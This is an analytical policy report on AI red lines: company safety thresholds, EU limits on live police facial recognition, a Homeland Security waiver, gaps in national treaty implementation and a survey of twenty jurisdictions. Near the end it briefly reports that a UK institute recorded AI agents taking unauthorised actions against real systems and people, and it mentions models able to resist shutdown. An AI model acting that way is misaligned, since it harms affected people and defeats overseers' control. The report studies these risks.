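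Acting on a forecast gives a company time to prepare before the dangerous model exists, which helps if safeguards take months to build. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, because another laboratory can't repeat a trial on a model that hasn't been built. A less cautious company with the same evidence could forecast slower progress and stay under its threshold. Anthropic's announcement carries some weight because companies can be sued over false statements in such filings, but most AI companies make no such filings about their safety thresholds.

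### How precise the companies' thresholds are

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study came from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how companies manage AI risks. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

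The frameworks were especially weak on thresholds. In older industries, the practice is to state first how much risk a company will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then derive thresholds from that. All twelve frameworks scored below 25 per cent on stating an acceptable level of risk. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Several judged risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their own rules. Many also reserved the right to decide later what to do, using phrases such as "may consider" about steps as serious as pausing development.

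These scores rate what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. The criteria come from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, so low marks were to be expected. But Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
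|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but copying would help much less with thresholds, because no company has handled them well.

Part of the problem is scientific. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Engineers at a nuclear power station can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each one is, but a general-purpose model operates in so many situations that nobody can draw up such a list. Under EU and Californian rules, companies are still expected to assess catastrophic risks, but can largely choose their own methods.

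A company could write that it accepts a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, but no outsider could tell whether it was keeping to it. It would be more useful to publish, before running a test, the result that will trigger each safeguard, as Anthropic did with its figure of 2.8 for biological weapons. Other scientists could then dispute the figure, repeat the test and see whether the company acted on the result.

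## Whether exceptions and waivers leave a ban standing: police facial recognition

Even a clear, sensibly placed ban can achieve little if the people it binds can easily get permission to break it. The EU's ban on live facial recognition by police has raised this worry from the start. The European Parliament backed a full ban in June 2023, but the deal negotiators reached that December included exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control and immigration enforcement, has gone further. Since September 2026, one of its officials has been able to waive the department's own bans on uses of AI.

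### What the ban covers

The AI Act forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places. The same guidelines that deal with emotion tracking in call centres, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), break this down into conditions:

- The system identifies people by comparing their faces, voices, gait or other biometric data with a database.
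- It works remotely, which means that people take no active part. Putting up a sign about the cameras does not change this.
- It works in real time, without a significant delay.
- The place is open to the public, even if visitors need a ticket. Prisons, border checkpoints and websites do not count.
- The police, or someone acting on their behalf, use the system for law enforcement.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this ban does not apply if any condition is missing, though the system may still be high-risk. The ban covers only use, so a company may sell such a system, and police may install cameras capable of live identification, without breaking it.

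Under the last condition, a shopping mall that uses live facial recognition on its own account to catch shoplifters is outside the ban, but the ban applies if the police ask the mall to do it for them. Even when the mall acts without the police, it may be breaking data protection law. The Dutch regulator formally warned a supermarket that had used the technology against shoplifters.

### The three objectives

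Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify someone suspected of one of 16 listed types of crime, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

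Even then, police may use the system only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The European Commission gives the example of a city festival, where police may not scan everyone at the entrances in the hope of catching somebody on a list of wanted drug traffickers. They may be able to scan for one wanted trafficker if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there. They do not always need a name, since they could search for members of a terrorist group that is planning an attack at a known time and place.

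One reason to require a specific target is that the software makes errors. Suppose it wrongly matches a face to a photograph once in 100,000 comparisons, and 20,000 people walk past the cameras. A search for one person involves 20,000 comparisons, so four out of five such searches would probably produce no false alarm. With a watchlist of 1,000 people, the software makes 20 million comparisons and produces about 200 false alarms, each of which could lead officers to stop the wrong person.

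### Searching a square for a child

Suppose a man has abducted a nine-year-old girl, and a witness tells the police that the two are heading for a market square. The police want the cameras there to compare every face with her photograph. This is what the Act requires:

1. The country must already have a law that allows such searches. The exceptions give the police no power by themselves, and a country that passes no law keeps a complete ban. The law must state which objectives and crimes it covers, and the government must send it to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it.
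2. The police force must have assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights. The assessment covers the passers-by as well as the girl, and asks whether less intrusive methods would work.
3. The force must have registered the system in an EU database, in a section that the public cannot see.
4. A court or an independent authority must approve this particular search. It has to be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate, and limited to the right place, time and people.
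5. If the software reports a match, the police must check it. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, on the basis of the match alone.
6. After the search, the force must notify two regulators, one for AI and one for data protection. These report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes annual totals.

If there is no time to reach a judge, the police may switch the system on first but must request approval within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Registration can also wait in an emergency, but the impact assessment cannot, so a force that has not prepared one cannot lawfully use the system even to search for a missing child.

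Preparing these assessments may be harder than it sounds. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its analysis, the European Commission had provided interim guidance but had not published its template for them.

Different rules can apply to the search for a child who has wandered off. In some countries, searching for a vulnerable person is an administrative matter unless the police suspect a crime. An administrative search is not "law enforcement", so it falls under general data protection law instead of the ban. The police could therefore use the same cameras without the judge's approval that the Act would otherwise require.

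### Four small changes

Altering one detail of the abduction case is enough to change the rule that applies:

| Change to the search | What applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exception for victims of abduction | Banned unless the police meet the conditions above |
| Police search the recordings the next day | Rules for high-risk systems | Regulated |
| An officer compares the girl's face only with her own passport | Data protection law | Outside the ban |
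| The police are looking for a pickpocket | The ban, with no exception | Banned even if a judge agrees |
| The cameras look for frightened faces and identify nobody | Rules for high-risk systems | Regulated |

The next-day search falls outside the ban because it is no longer in real time. The European Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person is likely to have left the place. The Act treats live searches more strictly partly because officers act on them immediately and have little chance to correct a mistake. The stricter treatment makes sense as a guard against wrongful stops, but it does little for someone who wants to attend a demonstration without the police finding out, since a later search of the recordings identifies her just as well. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024) is a legal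 commentary on this distinction.

Other laws can still forbid uses that the ban does not cover. The Commission gives the example of police using recorded footage and social media photographs to identify the organiser of a protest that the authorities were not notified of. The AI Act does not ban this, but the Commission notes that the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in a similar case, *Glukhin v Russia*, in 2023. The court found both live and retrospective facial recognition disproportionate because the protester had posed no risk to public order or transport safety.

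The regulation of police searches of old recordings has little effect yet, because the postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 also covers law enforcement, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until then, these searches are mostly governed by data protection and human rights law. The delay also affects the permitted live searches, because it postpones the requirement that two trained people separately confirm each match, but the ban on acting on a match alone already applies.

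The ban concerns systems that search a database to find out who somebody is. The passport check is outside it because the software compares the girl's face with one picture to confirm whether she is the person named in her passport.

A phone app that police in Frankfurt began testing in early 2026 comes much closer to the edge of the ban. *Mobile Gesichtserkennung*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how officers photograph suspects who cannot or will not identify themselves. The app compares the photo with those of almost 5.5 million people in a police database and can display a name and date of birth during the stop. This is clearly identification, and it happens at once, often in the street. It is less clear whether it is "remote", because the person is standing in front of the officer but has not chosen to use the system. The Commission says that secretly photographing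 someone for an immediate search may break the ban, depending on the circumstances. Courts would have to decide whether photographing someone openly is different.

The pickpocket is the clearest case, since petty theft is not among the 16 types of crime. The Commission takes the same view of burglary, even where police have witnesses' descriptions of a suspect and limit the search to one neighbourhood and one weekend. Armed robbery is on the list, so the police could apply for approval if the thief had carried a gun. The Act does not ban searching recordings afterwards, so if approval were refused, the police could still try to identify the pickpocket once the square had emptied, but they would lose the chance to catch him on the spot.

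Looking for frightened faces is not identification, and the separate ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools. The Commission discusses a similar case in which police screen the crowd in a football stadium for aggression. Neither ban prohibits this, but the police break the ban on live identification if the system then starts identifying violent fans in the part of the stadium where it detected aggression.

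### Use of the exceptions in Germany

Frankfurt offers the best evidence so far on how police use the exceptions. Police there have run live facial recognition in the red-light district around the main station since July 2025, under a Hesse state law. *Rotlichtviertel Frankfurt am Main*, another netzpolitik.org article, reports that 19 of the 29 police cameras there are suitable for it. Police may search for terrorists, missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and need a judge's order for each search. The list is narrower than EU law allows because it leaves out people suspected of other serious crimes, such as murder or drug trafficking.

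By April 2026 police had searched for "a low two-digit number" of people, with one success. But the state's interior ministry said that the technology had helped to solve several cases, and gave the example of a missing 16-year-old whom police found very quickly (WNOZ's *Mehr Kameras und KI gegen Straftaten*, a report from the news agency dpa). The two accounts are hard to reconcile without a public record of each search and its result.

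In August the police announced another success. A hospital had reported a 52-year-old patient missing, and the police considered him a danger to himself. The system recognised him near the station, a member of staff checked the image, and a patrol took him back. F-News' *Gesichtserkennung in Frankfurt*, which is openly hostile to the technology, calls it good news that the police found him, but objects that they are using a lucky case to advertise a system that scans everybody.

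The scanning of passers-by is also being challenged in Frankfurt's administrative court. The plaintiffs, Juanita Henning and Gerhard Walentowitz, are on the board of Doña Carmen, an advice centre for sex workers in view of one of the cameras. A civil liberties group, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, is supporting their lawsuit. Henning says that the women want to remain anonymous to protect themselves and their families from stigma. According to WNOZ, the ministry responds that the system holds passers-by's facial data only briefly and deletes them immediately if there is no match. Deletion limits what the police can do with the data later, but it does not help a woman who stays away from the centre because she cannot tell whom the police are looking for that day.

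Hesse has kept the list of objectives short while adding cameras. The system now also covers two squares in Frankfurt's shopping district, and the state government wants to use it across Hesse. In July 2026 Germany's governing parties proposed letting the federal police match live camera images too, according to *Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten* (2026). *KI für alle* (Jennissen, 2026) describes this as part of a wave of federal and state laws that greatly expand police use of AI. Hungary instead extended facial recognition to minor offences, which raises the question of whether a national law can exceed the EU's limits.

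There is little evidence from the rest of the EU. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published an annual report on live identification, so public information about Frankfurt comes mainly from police press releases and journalists' questions.

### The Homeland Security waiver

Homeland Security issued the first version of its AI rules, Directive 139-08, in January 2025. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists the banned uses. Staff could not rely on AI alone to make an arrest, impose a civil penalty or refuse someone benefits. They also could not use AI for "unlawful or improper" large-scale surveillance, or to profile people improperly by race, religion or predicted behaviour.

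The revised directive of September 2026 keeps the bans with few changes but allows the department's chief AI officer to waive "any requirement", including prohibited uses. MeriTalk reports that the officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons for the waiver, which must also be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

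Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called this "a rule that comes with its own off switch", according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. He objected that waivers never expire, the department need not tell Congress or the public about them, and the privacy and civil rights offices do not review them independently. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, expects any competent AI officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

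Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of the department, replied that its use of AI is subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements. The question arose partly because ICE had awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crimes in advance. A spokesperson said that ICE would check any AI used under the contract for consistency with the directive. But a use can be consistent with the directive once the officer has waived the relevant ban, so this does not answer the critics.

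A waiver must be lawful, so it cannot permit "unlawful" surveillance and matters only for surveillance that is legal but "improper". A waiver could do more damage to the ban on relying on AI alone. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* describes Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE agents have used since 2025 to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. The Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, and a court might find that a match is not enough. But a court would consider that question only after the arrest, whereas the directive's ban requires the agent to look for other evidence beforehand.

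Government-wide policy is a weaker limit than it appears, because its strictest safeguards apply only to "high-impact" uses of AI, and the Department of Homeland Security does much of the classifying. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that in 2026 Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers. The agency gave no justification and deleted the information it had published on managing the tool's risks.

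There is a reasonable case for some kind of waiver, because the directive covers everything from airport screening to disaster relief and its drafters cannot have foreseen every emergency. An official who records her reasons for departing from a rule also leaves better evidence than one who quietly decides that the surveillance is not "improper". Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reports that the officer has used the new power. The critics mostly object to the missing limits, which the department could add while keeping the waiver.

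### When an exception becomes an escape

An exception leaves a ban standing if the people who want to cross the line cannot decide for themselves when it applies. The EU and Homeland Security have made different choices on each of the points that determine this:

| | EU exceptions for live identification | Homeland Security waiver |
|---|---|---|
| What it can permit | Searches for three listed objectives | Any prohibited use that other law and policy allow |
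| Who decides | A court or independent authority | The department's chief AI officer |
| Outside review | Before each search, or on a request made within 24 hours | None required |
| How long it lasts | As long as strictly necessary for the search | No expiry date |
| Who is told | Two regulators, then the public through yearly totals | Officials inside the department |

Who grants the exception probably matters most. The European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a prosecutor involved in an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to data for it, and suggests that the same applies to police facial recognition. The chief AI officer has a similar conflict, since she works for the department that wants the waiver. The Pentagon's urgent waiver for autonomous weapons has the same weakness, although it cannot remove the legal review. Requiring a judge's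 approval is no guarantee either, because she hears the police's reasons for the search and normally nobody represents the people who would be scanned.

When police seek approval only after a search, a refusal can discourage future bad searches but cannot prevent that one. A search of a market square may last three hours. By the time a judge rejects an urgent request, the cameras may have scanned thousands of people, and the police may have stopped some of them. Deleting the data does not undo those scans and stops. The EU limits the problem by allowing a late request only when an earlier one was objectively impossible. If police forces used the urgent route for most searches, the requirement for prior approval would have little effect.

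Time limits are the EU's weakest point. The Act sets no maximum length for a search and lets the authority extend it, and the judge assesses each search separately. Twelve consecutive 30-day searches would keep the cameras in a square identifying people for 360 days of the year. Even if every search had a named target and a judge's order, residents would experience something close to the permanent surveillance that the ban was meant to prevent. A national law could avoid this by capping the total days a force may use live identification in one place.

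The yearly reports may not reveal such a pattern. The Act requires them to include the number of decisions on requests and their results, so they should show whether judges ever refuse. But the twelve searches would appear as twelve approvals, just as twelve searches lasting an afternoon each would.

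## How national implementation opens gaps below an international rule

The AI Act's limits on live facial recognition apply to police in nearly every EU country without any national statute, but most international bans depend on further steps by national governments. Governments have to ratify the treaty, pass a statute, give an agency the power and money to enforce it, and rely on that agency to interpret the rule as the negotiators intended. An implementation gap, the difference between what an international rule requires and what national law and practice deliver, can open at any of these steps.

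### A treaty without a statute

A treaty does not bind a chemist who makes nerve agent in his garage, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass criminal laws against what it forbids, according to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps governments draft such laws. Japan had no law against making sarin when the Aum Shinrikyo cult produced the gas and killed people with it in 1994 and 1995, shortly before the treaty came into force. Parliament passed one the month after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway.

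Inspectors also depend on national statutes for their information. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how the declarations Britain sends the inspectorate every year draw on figures from companies and universities. Without a law requiring firms to hand over those figures, a government can only request them.

The inspectorate, the OPCW, counts how many members have done this work. It looks for seven "initial measures" that even a country without a chemical industry needs:

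- definitions that match the treaty's
- controls on toxic chemicals, with reports on imports and exports
- a list of forbidden acts
- penalties
- criminal law that also covers acts committed abroad
- a legal basis for more detailed regulations
- a national authority to run the system

OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the position on 31 July 2025:

| Legislation | Members | Share |
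|---|---|---|
| Covers all seven measures | 130 | 67% |
| Covers some of them | 36 | 19% |
| None, or none reported | 27 | 14% |

If a chemist from a country with all seven measures sets up a laboratory in a country with none, the local police may have no chemical weapons offence to charge him with. His own country can prosecute him, but only because its law covers what he does abroad. If it had passed only the other six measures, he could work undisturbed until he hurt somebody.

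The OPCW counted 118 members with full legislation in its 2021 report and 128 in its 2024 report, an increase of only about three a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 members would need another 21 years, and the treaty is already 29 years old. By contrast, 192 of the 193 members have designated a national authority, which takes much less effort than getting a bill through parliament.

These figures come from governments themselves. If a government did not answer the OPCW's request for an update, its classification generally stayed as it was, and only nine of the 27 members in the bottom row replied in 2025. Some of the others may have laws that nobody has reported, and a country in the top row may have a thorough law that its police are unfamiliar with.

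The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. There appears to be no official count of their legislation comparable to the OPCW's. In 1991 members agreed to declare their relevant laws to one another. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* reports that the vast majority have consistently failed to do so, although participation has improved in recent years. Reasons for missing or ineffective laws include parliaments' competing priorities and some governments' lack of money for enforcement, according to CBW Events.

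What an AI treaty banned would determine how many countries needed good statutes to enforce it. A limit on the largest training runs could work with good statutes in a few countries, because most of the computing power is in the United States and China. A ban on undressing apps would need a statute almost everywhere, since a developer can run such an app from any country with an internet connection.

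### Exemptions in the text

Negotiators write some gaps into a treaty before any parliament gets involved. The best example in AI is the framework convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and will be the first binding international treaty on AI once it comes into force.

The text, which the EU's own Council reproduces in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), treats the same software differently depending on who runs it. Take a system that matches faces in a crowd against a database:

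| Who runs the system | What the convention requires of the state |
|---|---|
| City police, or a company working for them | Apply the convention in full |
| A shopping mall, for its own purposes | Apply its principles, or take "other appropriate measures" |
| An agency protecting national security | Nothing under the convention, but the agency must still respect human rights law |
| The army, for national defence | Nothing, because defence is outside the convention |

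Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take other appropriate measures, and it may change its choice at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed three declarations by late October 2026. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, which could mean a strict consumer protection law or a voluntary code, because the convention requires only that the measures fit its object and purpose.

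The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. When it did not succeed, it urged member states to accept full coverage when they ratify, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. It also wanted to limit states' freedom to invoke national security. The national security exemption is wide partly because each state decides, at least at first, which of its activities protect its security, so a government could claim that monitoring a protest movement does.

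The convention does not ban any use of AI. Article 16 requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that wants emotion recognition in schools can therefore comply by deciding that the practice is compatible with all three. A government that decides otherwise must consider a ban but need not adopt one. Campaigners can still use the clause to ask a minister which uses the government has assessed and what it concluded.

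The treaty's enforcement is light. A state must report on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, saw "no strict enforcement criteria" and thought this could limit the treaty's effect.

The convention does not yet bind anyone. It has 21 signatories, including all the G7 countries, according to a Council of Europe leaflet, although France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and no other signatory had done so by late October. The convention enters into force a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members, according to the website of Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general. The EU is not a member, so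 it counts towards the five but not the three. If four more signatories ratified in mid-December 2026, the treaty would start to apply on 1 April 2027.

### Optional parts and late enforcers

States can also join a treaty without accepting all of it. A country that joins the convention on conventional weapons has to accept at least two of its protocols and may refuse the rest. Israel belongs to the convention but has not accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons. If the text on autonomous weapons due by 2028 becomes another protocol, Russia and the United States could help write it and then refuse to be bound by it while staying in the convention.

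A rule that binds everyone still needs a regulator to enforce it. The AI Act's first bans applied from 2 February 2025, but member states had until 2 August to name the responsible authorities and set fines. For those six months, no regulator was responsible for stopping a company that broke a ban, though a victim could try the courts. Many governments missed the August deadline, and many authorities still lacked legal powers in June 2026.

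National bodies need money as much as legal powers to apply an international rule. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten new posts. A rule assigned to an office like that is formally in place at the national level, but few people there have time to apply it.

### Hungary and the meaning of "real-time"

Hungary tested the AI Act during those six months without regulators. On 18 March 2025 its parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, tied the right of assembly to a 2021 law restricting what minors could see about homosexuality and gender change, which allowed the police to ban the annual Budapest Pride march. People who attended a banned march risked fines of up to €500, and the police could use facial recognition against anyone suspected of a petty offence, including the marchers, according to eucrim's *Hungary*, a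 review of rule-of-law developments in 2025.

The AI Act lets police use live identification to look for suspects in 16 types of serious crime, and attending a banned march is not one of them. Hungarian police would therefore break the Act's ban if they identified marchers in real time, and no judge could authorise them to do so. The Act's ban would not apply if they identified the marchers afterwards.

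Suppose an officer photographs a woman at 3 p.m., and she marches until six. A match ten minutes later would count as real-time, since the Act includes short delays so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting. A match the next morning would probably not, because by then she would have gone home. She would receive the same fine either way. Someone deciding whether to march has no reason to care which method the police will use, but whether the match is legal depends on the method.

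The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* argues that the Hungarian system is real-time because it can take new images and identify people automatically through a direct connection to the national forensic institute. It argues that a retrospective system uses material that somebody else recorded for another reason. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis from a network of digital rights groups, also concludes that the law breaches the ban.

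Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports a different view from a Commission spokesperson, who told journalists that the answer would depend on whether police used the technology live or afterwards. The disagreement resembles the one over autonomous weapons, with the civil liberties group looking mainly at what the system can do and the Commission at what officers do with it. The Act's text partly supports both readings. It bans the use of a "real-time" system, which sounds like a type of machine, but it defines that type by how quickly the identification happens. The Commission's reading has a practical weakness, because outsiders rarely know when the police ran a match.

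Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, told Euronews (2025) that Hungary would be "the first big test". Laura Caroli, who negotiated the Act alongside him, said that police could no longer use facial recognition in such operations, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. The Act exempts systems used only for national security, but it is hard to argue that fining someone €500 for joining a parade serves that purpose.

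An EU regulation overrides a conflicting national law, and a Hungarian judge who found a conflict would have to set the national law aside. But a judge can do this only in a case before the court. Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with an estimated 200,000 people, a record, according to DW (2026), and the police later said they would not fine those who had marched. As a result, none of the marchers had a fine to challenge.

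The other way to get a ruling is for the Commission to take a member state to court. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reports that three rights groups asked it to start such proceedings over Hungary's facial recognition powers. EFF, the American digital rights group, complained that the Commission had not answered an earlier request for interim measures. The Commission does not appear to have opened a case about the technology.

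Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026, and soon afterwards the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law. The new interior minister said that Pride "must be made possible", but the government did not plan to repeal the 2025 legislation immediately, according to Brussels Signal. The march took place legally in June. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the bans on portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity from the 2021 law.

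The October vote was about content for minors. Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch had warned other provisions used against Pride would survive the vote. The wider police powers in the 2025 package to use facial recognition for petty offences appear to remain. The present government has shown no wish to use them on a Pride march, but a later one could. No court seems to have decided what "real-time" means for a system like Hungary's.

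### States that go further

National law can also be stricter than the international rule. The Council of Europe's convention expressly allows its parties to give people wider protection, and the EU already does so by banning practices that the convention only asks governments to consider banning. Within the EU, Hesse's short list of permitted live face searches is another example.

EU countries have less freedom elsewhere. The AI Act sets common rules for a single market, so a government generally cannot add its own restrictions on selling or using AI systems unless the Act allows them. The Act does allow laws that protect workers better. A country could therefore forbid the call centre tool that analyses agents' voices for training, which the Commission's guidelines would permit. The gap between European and national law would then benefit employees, who would no longer depend on a disputed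 exemption.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Hungary is one country with an unusual government. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 national jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. All of them write rules for AI but have no company training the most advanced models.

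Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for provisions that deal specifically with general-purpose AI. The search covered provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, setting bans and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model helped find and classify most of the provisions, and a researcher checked every entry against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each place. If a full search found nothing on a subject, the team recorded the absence as a finding.

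Of 382 provisions found in 101 documents, only 85, or 22 per cent, were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies and bills that no parliament had passed. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, although two of the ten, France and Germany, are bound by EU law.

Of the 382 provisions, 127 prohibit something. Ninety of these ban uses of AI, 24 ban capabilities and 13 ban harmful outcomes. Schwab and colleagues attribute the larger number of use bans to older law. Many countries already had laws on election fraud or images of child abuse, which a legislature can extend to AI with a short amendment, but no older law forbids building a machine that could resist being switched off.

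The campaign for red lines concentrates on dangerous capabilities, but only a fifth of the capability-based bans are binding, compared with about half of the use-based ones. Ten of the 24 capability-based bans come from the United Arab Emirates, mostly in guidance. The sample contains one ban concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. None of the bans specifies the level of capability at which it takes effect. Diplomats drafting a treaty on these subjects would have almost no national practice to copy.

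Only 44 per cent of the bans name any way to detect a breach. Applying the study's percentages to the 127 bans gives roughly this breakdown:

| What the ban provides | Approximate number of bans |
|---|---|
| No way to detect a breach | 71 |
| The regulated company or body monitors itself | 31 |
| A detection method, but nobody named to carry it out | 17 |
| An outside monitor, such as a police force or certification body | 8 |

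Absolute bans are the least likely to name a detection method, and 27 of the 39 do not. This is less serious than it sounds because many of them are criminal laws, and a murder statute doesn't explain how the police will find out about murders either. Complaints from victims can expose many sexual deepfakes, but nobody can complain about a dangerous ability inside an unreleased model, so omitting a detection method is far more serious in a ban on capabilities.

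The study has limits that affect how reliable the 22 per cent figure is. It counts sections of text, so a long statute scores higher than a short one with the same effect. It leaves out defence and national security, where some bans on weapons-related AI may exist. It also records legal form, which can differ from practical effect. A Japanese expert told the team that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. One of the five co-authors works for The Future Society, which helps to run the campaign for red lines, though the results are hardly favourable to that campaign.

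### Closing gaps at home before a deal abroad

Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments can close many of these gaps by themselves, before countries agree on which abilities to ban. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has power to act on what it finds. Across ten test runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute has no statutory mandate and cannot make a developer change a model. Parliament could give it that power without any other country's agreement.

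Dubai's financial district has already made a repair of this kind. Its 2023 data protection rules banned certain commercial uses of AI unless companies met conditions, but there was nobody to check that they did. In 2026 the district set up a system of accredited outside bodies to certify that companies comply.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose work the study takes as the sceptical case, doubts that such countries can do much about the most powerful models. In his view the EU's AI Act has faltered because governments keep delaying it and enforcing it against the leading American developers would be politically risky. He also argues that no treaty can bind an American government that regards control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Countries without such an industry already suffer the disruption of AI and get few of the gains, and he thinks trying to constrain the developers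 from outside now does these countries more harm than good. He would have them govern how people and companies use AI within their borders.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which gap a government wants to close. Assigning an inspector to enforce a deepfake ban, or setting a deadline for reporting incidents, is the kind of work Leicht recommends, and the study finds that most of the twenty have concentrated on it. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk systems supports his doubts about ambitious frameworks, but it does not show that a modest repair to an existing law would fail.

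His objection is stronger for dangerous abilities. A country that gave its testing institute real powers could keep a model off its own market, but it could not stop the developer from building the model or selling it in neighboring countries. The country would still be exposed to a risk such as help with biological weapons, because the attacker may live anywhere. The country's leverage over the developer depends on how much the developer wants its customers.

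The size of the gap also depends on whether developers make one model for the whole world. Christoph, an analyst whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for strict markets. Iradukunda, whom they also cite, replies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safety measures in the model itself, which are expensive to vary by country. If she is right, companies that sign the code will apply those measures everywhere, and people in countries with no law will get some of the benefit. The code is voluntary, so it covers only the companies that choose to sign. A better test will come when the AI Office first orders a developer to fix a model and outsiders can check whether the company fixed it only for Europe.
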